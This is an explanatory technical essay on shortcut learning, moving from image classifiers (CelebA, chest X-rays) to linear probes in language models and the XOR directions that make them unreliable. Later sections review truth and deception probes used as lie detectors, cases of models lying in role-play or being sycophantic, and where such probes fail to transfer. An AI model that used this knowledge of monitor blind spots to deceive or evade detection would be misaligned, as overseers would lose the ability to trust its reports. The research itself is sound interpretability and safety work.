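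Schrouff and colleagues searched directly for the confounder and found little. They checked how balancing changed the correlations between blond hair and the other 39 recorded attributes. The correlation with black hair, which is a different value of the same trait, increased most. The correlations with bushy eyebrows, baldness and hats changed less. The researchers suggest that small effects may combine or that an unrecorded attribute is responsible.

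Results from other researchers suggest that weak training explains much of the gap. Idrissi and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on subsampled CelebA data with only about a third more images than Schrouff and colleagues used. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists 88.9% for group DRO, with an average accuracy of 92.9%. A shortcut may still contribute, since it helps a network more when the network recognises hair colour poorly. The case study therefore neither establishes a second confounder nor rules out a mixed feature.

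### Testing the network's features

Chew and Wang test for an entangled representation by swapping the core or shortcut part of an image. This is a more direct test than pre-training, which changes many things about the network at once, but it requires images in which the two parts can be separated. In their results, adding an extra layer before the new last layer raised the Core Effect Percentage by only 1.4 points, which suggests that a slightly more flexible readout cannot undo the mixing.

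Last-layer retraining is less useful for diagnosis because it may bring little improvement even when the core information is separable rather than entangled. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that the gains strongly followed the difference in balance between the two training stages. Gains were significant only when the data for the new layer had a larger share of minority examples than the original training data. A new layer may therefore help little if the network has already trained on balanced data.

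Another common test is a probe, a linear classifier like the one Schrouff and colleagues used to recover Z from the internal features of the coloured-digit networks. On CelebA they fit the probe on balanced data, because on the original data it could predict gender from hair colour alone. Probes often succeed, and *SHORTKIT-ML*, a software framework that combines several shortcut detectors for medical images, cites work in which they recovered sensitive attributes from networks' internal features. Alloula and colleagues measure how far apart groups lie in these features. They present evidence, which they call preliminary, that a group's share of the training data matters because of this separation.

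A probe can find the group attribute even if the classifier does not use it, because the last layer may give no weight to the direction the probe found. A probe can also find functions of label and group when the images contain no mixed feature. If a network encodes Y and Z separately, a linear probe can compute Y OR Z by checking whether their sum is at least 1, and Y AND Z by checking whether it is 2. A linear probe cannot get XOR right in all four cells from these separate encodings, so finding XOR shows that the network encodes something more, but not that the output depends on it.

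### Changing how much the network encodes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested more directly whether a network uses the group attribute. They varied how strongly the network encoded the attribute and measured whether its fairness changed too. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with age as the attribute. A second output predicted age from the same internal features, and a scaling factor determined whether training strengthened the age information in those features or removed it. They did five training runs at each of 25 scaling factors.

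The test compares, across networks, a probe's average error in predicting age (in years) with how strongly the network's error rates vary with age. A negative rank correlation means that networks with larger probe errors, and so less age information, were fairer. This is taken as a sign of shortcut learning.

| Training data | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
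| Age difference between labels increased | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Ages balanced between labels | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The experiment also shows that probing is not enough, because networks can encode age about equally well when only some of them are seriously unfair. Among networks whose probes were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and by about 47% for those trained on the data with a larger age difference.

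In a test on skin photographs, a network was less sensitive to acne in older patients and encoded age strongly, but the correlation was not significant (−0.177, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, and suggest that acne may look different in older patients or that the labels may be less accurate. But the correlation is close to the −0.224 for the original X-rays, so the two results hardly justify opposite conclusions. Brown and colleagues also caution that the method detects shortcuts without measuring their strength, and that it can mislead if the intervention barely changes the encoding or if some groups are small.

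This method should detect an OR feature on balanced data. Among examples without the label, the feature equals the group attribute, so removing information about the group discourages the network from using the feature and narrows the equalized-odds gap. A second shortcut that reveals the group would give the same result. The method would miss an XOR combination as long as the network keeps computing it, because its output equals the label and leaves no equalized-odds gap to narrow.

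### Examples that break the rule

When the group attribute is visible, testing a trained network on inputs where the feature does not follow its rule is the only one of these approaches that can show the network relies on an XOR combination. Developers may already have such inputs. In the example with generated bird pictures, the 50 real pictures of waterbirds on land lack the traces that usually accompany that combination, so they can serve as a test set if the developer keeps them out of training.

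Comparing them with held-out generated pictures also separates the XOR combination from an ordinary background shortcut:

| What the network relies on | Generated waterbirds on land | Real waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| The bird's shape | right | right |
| The background alone | wrong | wrong |
| The background and the traces | right | wrong |

Fifty photographs are enough to detect complete reliance on the traces. If the network is right on all 50, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate on such photographs is below about 6%. Partial reliance is harder to detect, because the standard error of an accuracy measured on 50 photographs can be as high as 7 percentage points.

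Accuracy can also fall for other reasons. Real photographs may be harder to classify than generated ones, so the developer should also test real waterbirds on water. For edited images, the developer can compare the result with that of an equally large edit that leaves the suspected feature alone. The greater limitation is that the developer has to suspect the feature first, since testing pictures without generator traces would not detect reliance on a watermark.

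The table compares the tests on balanced data. "Specific" means the result points to that cause in particular, "reacts" means the test can respond but other causes could give the same result, and "blind" means the test does not detect the cause.

| Test | OR, group hidden | OR, group visible | XOR, group visible | Second shortcut | Entangled representation | Too little data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
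| Loss with and without Z (synergy) | reacts | blind | blind | reacts if it depends on Z | blind | blind |
| Unique information in S | reacts | reacts | blind if cells are equal | blind | blind | blind |
| Pre-training, then penalty | reacts | reacts | blind | reacts | reacts | reacts |
| Probe for Z | reacts | reacts | reacts | reacts if it depends on Z | reacts | blind |
| Changing how strongly the network encodes Z | reacts | reacts | blind | reacts if it depends on Z | reacts | blind |
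| Swapping parts of the image | reacts | reacts | reacts | reacts if swapped | specific | blind |
| Training on more data | blind | blind | blind | blind | blind | specific |
| Examples that break the rule for S | specific | specific | specific | blind | blind | blind |

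## XOR directions in language models and the reliability of probes

Researchers also look for XOR features inside language models, where the question is what a probe has learned to read. They run a model on a text, record the activations (the numbers that one layer computes) and train a linear classifier on them to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. If h is the list of activations, this linear probe outputs

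σ(w·h + c),

where σ turns any number into a probability. The weights w pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. A reliable truth probe could serve as a lie detector, because it wouldn't depend on what the model chooses to write.

Let a be the property the probe should detect, which corresponds to the label, and b another attribute of the text, which corresponds to the group attribute. If the activations also contain a direction for a⊕b, the probe may learn to use it.

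### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks tested the claim that a language model which linearly represents two features also linearly represents their XOR, even when the model has no evident use for it. He expected to refute the claim. A model "linearly represents" a feature in this sense if some linear probe can predict the feature accurately, whether or not the model uses the probe's direction. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had argued more narrowly that this held in one setting his colleagues had studied and was probably common.

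Marks took about 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and a negated version of each. He put "Alice:" before half of the pairs and "Bob:" before the rest. Each text had three binary features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. He recorded LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop and trained probes on 80% of the texts. On the other 20%, probes for the XORs of these features had perfect or near-perfect accuracy, including the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which has no natural meaning. He got the same result with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

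The baseline for these results is 75%, because a probe that computes OR already gets three of the four cells right for XOR. Other attempts came closer to it:

| Model | Features | Accuracy on their XOR |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | "Alice", "not" | perfect or nearly so |
| LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights | "Alice", "not" | no better than 75% |
| An unnamed company's internal model | "Alice", sentiment of a product review | at most 75% |
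| Pythia-70m, a very small model | not stated | above 75% only in the last layer, at one stage of training |

The third row is a preliminary result that another researcher reported with low confidence. Still, that probe classified each of the two features with over 90% accuracy, so the claim may not hold for every pair of features in every model.

The strongest version of the claim, that a model represents the XOR of any two features it represents, is impossible. If the model represents a⊕b and c, it should also represent a⊕b⊕c, and so on for every larger XOR. By a theorem of Forster, reading all the XORs of n independent features without error takes roughly 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions at each layer, which is enough for at most 24 features. The theorem does not rule out representing just the XORs of two features, because there are far fewer of them (276 for 24 features).

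### Rivals that fit the training data equally well

Suppose b is 0 in every training text. Then a⊕b equals a, and the two directions fit the labels equally well. If b is 1 in the texts where someone later uses the probe, a⊕b is the opposite of a, so a probe that relied on a⊕b alone would be wrong every time.

With k constant attributes, the XOR of a with all the attributes in any non-empty set of them is an alternative to a that the probe could learn. There are 2^k − 1 such alternatives, or 1,023 for k = 10. If one attribute then changes, 512 of them reverse and the other 511 still agree with a.

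A probe does not normally pick one direction. It combines all those that fit, so the damage depends on their strength. Suppose the directions for a and a⊕b are at right angles, and the activations move r times as far along the second as along the first. A simple kind of probe takes as its weights the difference between the average activations of the two classes, which gives the two directions weights in the ratio 1 to r. Their contributions in training add up to 1 + r². When b changes, the second one reverses and leaves 1 − r². The gap between the average outputs for the two classes therefore shrinks to

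(1 − r²) / (1 + r²)

of its size in training. At r = 1 nothing is left and the probe is guessing. At r = 1/2 it keeps 60% of the gap, and at r = 1/5 it keeps 92%.

Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements. The XOR of "Alice" and truth must therefore be a much weaker feature than truth, even though a probe can be trained to detect it. Truth probes transferred less well from ordinary statements to negated ones.

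### Are weak directions harmless?

Shah expects XOR directions to be weak in general. He argues that basic features are more useful to a model than their XORs, so more of the model's capacity should go to them, and that XORs of three or more features should be even weaker. This fits Marks's plots, where "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. Marks had already considered in his post that XOR directions might be weaker, but he wrote that the reason was not obvious and that even a weak XOR direction would do some damage.

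A calculation gives some support to both views, and how fast the larger XORs fade turns out to matter more than how weak any single one is. Suppose all 1,023 rivals had a strength of 0.1. Each would be negligible alone, but together they would outweigh a, and a change in one attribute would cut the probe's gap to 9% of its training size. If instead every extra attribute in an XOR weakens its direction by a further factor of r, the remaining gap after m attributes have changed is

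((1 − r²) / (1 + r²))^m,

however many constant attributes there are. At r = 1/5, a change in ten attributes still leaves 45%. This second pattern is closer to what researchers usually see, which is that probes transfer fairly well to similar texts and gradually get worse as the texts become less similar.

### By-product or useful computation

One suggested explanation for why a model represents the XOR of "Alice" and "not" is that any large network mixes its inputs so thoroughly that some direction will match the XOR by chance. Marks tested this by shuffling LLaMA's weights, and found that "Alice" and "not" remained readable but their XOR did not. Another researcher objected that a shuffled network has lost the general-purpose representations that might produce XORs as a by-product. In a separate test with small random networks, XORs became readable only when the input contained many copies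 of each feature, and trained language models do store information redundantly.

A second suggestion is interference. If the model computes the feature a slightly differently when b is present, perhaps because both rely on some of the same components, the difference is systematic and a probe can detect it. A third is that early layers compute many combinations in advance because later layers may need some of them. Marks leaned towards a fourth, that the probe adds up weak signals from many useful features, each slightly correlated with a combination of a and b, although he found this hard to reconcile with nearly perfect accuracy.

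In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) gives an example of a by-product. He trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with only three inputs switched on at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, so each pair could not have its own neuron. After training, each neuron had one of two weights on every input, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which weight.

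For any two inputs, the neurons therefore form four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs, B1 on the first only, B2 on the second only, and C on neither. If each letter also stands for the typical activation in its class, and we ignore the other inputs, the AND of the two is 4(A + C − B1 − B2). Other weights on the same neurons give other functions, including XOR, which is (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C) with the paper's simplified activations. So a network trained only on AND also represents XOR.

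Reading the XOR takes larger weights than reading a plain input, up to 13.3 instead of 4 in this simplified version. Newgas concludes that a probe trained to keep its weights small should favour the plain feature. The same figures suggest that the threshold may be a bigger problem than the XOR. One example is a class-average probe for the first input, trained only on examples where the second is off, with the two weights in the paper's typical proportions. Switching the second input on leaves 87% of the gap between the classes, but it also raises all the outputs, so examples with the first input off land almost exactly on the threshold. This toy network has no interference from other inputs, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about real models.

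### Labels help only if the attribute varies

Shah's practical advice was to train probes on labelled data. This solves the problem when b varies in the data, but not when b is constant, because a and a⊕b then fit the labels equally well. If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, a⊕b agrees with a in half of the examples, so a class-average probe gives it no weight. Retraining the last layer of an image classifier stops it from using an XOR shortcut for the same reason.

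The developer also doesn't need a list of the attributes, as long as they vary. If ten attributes vary like coin flips across 10,000 texts, each of the 1,023 rivals matches *a* on about half of the texts, give or take half a percentage point. The problem is attributes that stay fixed because nobody thought to vary them, such as the language or format of the texts.

XOR directions are a bigger problem for unsupervised probes than for supervised ones. Contrast Consistent Search (CCS), the best-known unsupervised method, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Truth has this property, but so does the XOR of truth with any attribute that the two versions share, such as "Alice". Adding "Bob" texts does not help, because the XOR still takes opposite values within every pair. Marks said he would feel better about CCS if XOR directions turned out not to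 matter in practice.

An OR direction behaves differently from an XOR direction. The two are related by

a∨b = (a + b + a⊕b) / 2,

so a probe can read OR exactly from a model that represents a, b and their XOR. The first term is a itself, so a class-average probe gives an OR direction some weight even on four equal cells. The failure is milder when it comes. If b was 0 in training and becomes 1, OR gets stuck at 1, so a probe that relied on it alone would call every statement true and be right half of the time. One that relied on XOR would never be right.

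### Truth and negation

The poor transfer to negated statements has a more specific explanation. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, collected true and false statements on six topics, negated each one, and modelled the activations as

average for the topic + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in ordinary statements and from true to false in negated ones.

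The product τp is an XOR in different notation. It is 1 when exactly one of "true" and "negated" holds, and −1 otherwise:

| Statement | True | Negated | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in the United States | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicago is in Mexico | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicago is not in the United States | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicago is not in Mexico | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This XOR has an obvious use, unlike the XOR of "Alice" and "not". It is 1 whenever the text pairs Chicago with the right country, and a model presumably has to work out whether the country is right before it can take "not" into account. The existence of t_P is therefore good evidence for one strong XOR direction but weak evidence for XORs of arbitrary features.

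These two directions also explain why a probe trained on ordinary statements fails on negated ones. In ordinary statements, truth moves the activations along t_G + t_P, so the probe learns that sum. In negated statements, truth moves them along t_G − t_P. The dot product of the sum and the difference is |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is near zero if the two directions are about equally strong. Bürger and colleagues found that such a probe does not accurately separate true from false negated statements. Using t_G alone, they separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. They found the same pattern in models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families.

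Their method, TTPD, learns t_G from equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, along with a direction for negation that lets it adjust the threshold. They compared it with logistic regression, CCS and Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe, which uses class averages. They trained all four on both kinds of statement. The table shows accuracy in percent on a topic left out of training, and on replies that LLaMA3-8B gave in role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent hides a termite problem.

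| Method | New topic | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 |
| Mass-mean probe | 92.2 | 90.5 |
| CCS | 84.8 | 73 |

The role-play figures come from 104 of the model's 208 replies. The first author sorted the replies by hand and kept only unambiguous lies and unambiguous truths, so the detectors were not tested on the harder half. With 104 replies, an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, but TTPD's lead over logistic regression is much larger than that.

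Negation was balanced in training, so it cannot explain why logistic regression lost almost 16 points. Every training text was a single factual sentence, whereas the role-play replies came after a scenario and a question. The drop could come from XORs of truth with these attributes, which were constant in training, or from ordinary features that happened to correlate with truth in the training sentences. Bürger and colleagues found some features of the second kind. After they removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction it used did not work for other topics. They therefore recommend using equal numbers of statements from each topic.

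### Probes in 2026

Later work tested truth probes on a wider range of lies, with mixed results. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but only to some existing tests of honesty. Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, did not transfer to the five types. Neither did probes trained on a kind of lying the paper calls expectation-inverted; their AUROC was about 0.28.

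The last probe therefore ranked true and false the wrong way round about 72% of the time, whereas a probe that had learned something irrelevant would have been near chance. A strong XOR direction would produce this reversal, but so would an ordinary feature whose correlation with truth changed sign between the datasets. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so the models do have a direction that works for every type. As with negation, the probe found that direction once the training data varied in the relevant way.

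The same paper found that sycophancy had more in common with the other types in base models, which are trained only to predict text, than in the chat models made from them. How well a probe transfers therefore depends on the model's later training as well as on the probe's data.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gives an example of an attribute that stayed fixed in a probe's training data without being noticed. The paper retested eight earlier linear probes that differed mainly in their training data. The truth probe based on the work of Marks, Tegmark and Bürger was trained only on bare statements, without the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, and it could fail in chat settings. The remedy was a version adapted to those markers. The failure alone is not enough to tell whether the cause was an XOR with the chat format, a shifted threshold or something else.

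Other attributes vary in training, but always together with the label. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) built datasets of 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples for four sizes of Gemma 3, and the two halves differ only in the instructions given to the model. The probe can therefore use any change of style that the instructions cause as a shortcut, which the paper describes as an inherent limitation of all contrastive datasets of this kind. Reweighting cannot help if the data contain no honest answers in the deceptive style, because there are no such examples to upweight.

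One response is to use different probes for different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for this after training probes on simple true and false facts and testing them on ten datasets of deceptive answers. Its most favourable comparison picks the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, so it gives an upper bound on what a developer could achieve. A developer choosing in advance would need to know what kind of lie to expect, much as balancing requires knowing which attribute to vary.

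These studies make it plausible that probes pick up combinations of truth with other attributes, but transfer failures alone cannot show that the combination is an XOR. The direct evidence for XOR directions comes largely from short, templated sentences and a few models. It supports the claim that some models represent XORs of two features they have no evident reason to combine, but not that all such directions are as strong as the features themselves. If they were, a probe trained on "Alice" would have failed on "Bob".
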